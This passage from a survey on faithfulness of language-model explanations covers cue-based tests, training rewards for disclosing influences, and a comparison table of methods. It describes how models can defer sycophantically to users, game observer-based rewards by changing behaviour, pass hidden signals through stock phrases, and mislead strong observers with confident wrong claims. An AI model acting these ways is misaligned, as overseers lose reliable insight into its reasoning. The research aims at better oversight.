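Explanations that named a word also improved on tasks outside the training data. After training on sentiment, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 points on natural language inference and 4.4 on news topics. The other two styles didn't transfer reliably to new tasks. But training in one style often helped with the others, which suggests the model had learned more than a fixed response format.

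### Training explanations to predict behaviour

Researchers can also use these tests as training rewards. Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought when it lets an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question. In their main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the changed question omits it. If the observer predicts wrongly, a copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence accurately, trying up to ten times until the observer succeeds. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

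With gpt-oss-120b on natural language inference, the observer detected 87% of cue-influenced answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. An observer that received only the answers didn't improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. In one example, the model had to judge whether it was wrong for someone to eat their husband's last donut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but it now admitted this in its reasoning, where it wrote that most people would consider it wrong and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

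These gains carried over to new cues and datasets, with limits. Training on general-knowledge questions raised a combined measure of detections and false alarms by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the measure rose only from 53% to 57%, even after training on such cues.

For more varied changes to the question, the improvement was only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Another experiment suggests that the improvement was small partly because an explanation can't cover every change that someone might later make. In that experiment, the researchers put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to guess in advance which cue to discuss.

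*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards a model for mentioning a factor exactly when it matters. This reward raised the correlation for random insertions from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. Supervised training had already taught both models to say, when asked directly, whether an insertion had changed their answers, but they still left that influence out of their explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it evidently require separate training.

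Llama showed slight transfer from random words to users' opinions, with a correlation of 0.178, but Qwen did not. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, particularly when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations reduce the risk of a false mention, but they could also omit context that a reader needs.

### How a model can satisfy the observer

A model can also earn these rewards by making its behaviour easier to predict. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, provide a simple setting for working this out. They trained a model to write sequences of flips for coins with different biases, then to report each coin's probability of heads. If a sequence has h heads and t tails and the model reports a probability p, the reward is

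h log p + t log(1 − p)

For 70 heads and 30 tails, reporting 0.7 gives the best score, −61.1 with natural logarithms, while reporting 0.5 gives −69.3. The reward therefore favours an accurate report as long as the flips are fixed. If the model could also change its flips, it could always write heads, report a probability of 1, and get the maximum score of zero.

In this experiment, Pres and colleagues rewarded only the reports. On coins they had left out of this training, the R² between the reported biases and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a second experiment, they had a model write rules for when it refuses requests. Training the rules to match the model's behaviour raised another model's accuracy in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour to match the rules cut failures on a safety test from 15.0% to 0.5%. Both approaches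 make the explanations more accurate, but the second does so by changing the model. That may be what a developer wants for safety, but it doesn't help an auditor learn how the earlier model behaved.

When one network produces both answers and explanations, rewarding the explanations can also change the answers. Hase and Potts found that giving too much weight to cases where the reasoning helped the observer could make the model follow cues more often, because in most of those cases a cue had changed its answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, the labels for which words mattered came from the model before training, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect the model's decisions shifting towards those labels. Using a separate, frozen model to make the predictions would prevent such changes. Otherwise, the developer should track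 how often the model's answers change during training.

The model could also still use a private code. If there are two possible answers and the model can anticipate that a cue will be removed, the observer only needs to know whether the cue mattered, and a stock phrase could convey that one bit. A faithful explanation should state this bit openly, so leakage in the earlier sense isn't a fault here. But the reward doesn't encourage the model to report anything else accurately. Such a code would be much less useful if the changes were of kinds absent from training and were chosen after the model wrote its explanation.

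Testing only with a weak observer can also hide errors. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to imitate their investigator's explanations of unexpected behaviour. The models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The final evaluation should therefore include observers of different strengths and compare each observer's accuracy with and without the explanation.

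### Comparing the tests

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery on the original input | The explanation determines the prediction | Whether the predictor used the stated reason | One verifier run per explanation, plus any training |
| Input contributions (CC-SHAP) | The answer and the explanation depend on similar words | Whether the explanation describes that dependence correctly | Many runs with parts of the input hidden |
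| Input reconstruction | The stated reasons are enough for the same answer | Whether the original answer relied on them | One more model answer, plus templates for each task |
| Word insertion | The explanation mentions a word that changed the answer | Influences that the editor never inserted | Four candidates at each of four positions, plus a trained editor for each dataset |
| Prediction on changed inputs | The explanation helps predict behaviour on similar inputs | Whether an outsider could have written it, and how the model behaves on less similar inputs | Two model answers, plus two predictions from each observer |
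| Most influential word | Changing the named word changes the answer | Predictions that rest on several words, and how the model used the word | One run per input word; Doi and colleagues needed 21 to 30 GPU-hours to build their training data for each model |
| Planted hint | The model reports a known influence when it matters | All other influences | Two model answers; a small training run by Hase and Potts cost about $6.25 |
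| Prompt edits for unplanned behaviour | A claim about what would change the behaviour is true | The internal mechanism, and causes that no clean edit can isolate | About $1 to $2 per investigation with Claude Opus, or under a tenth of that with a cheaper model |
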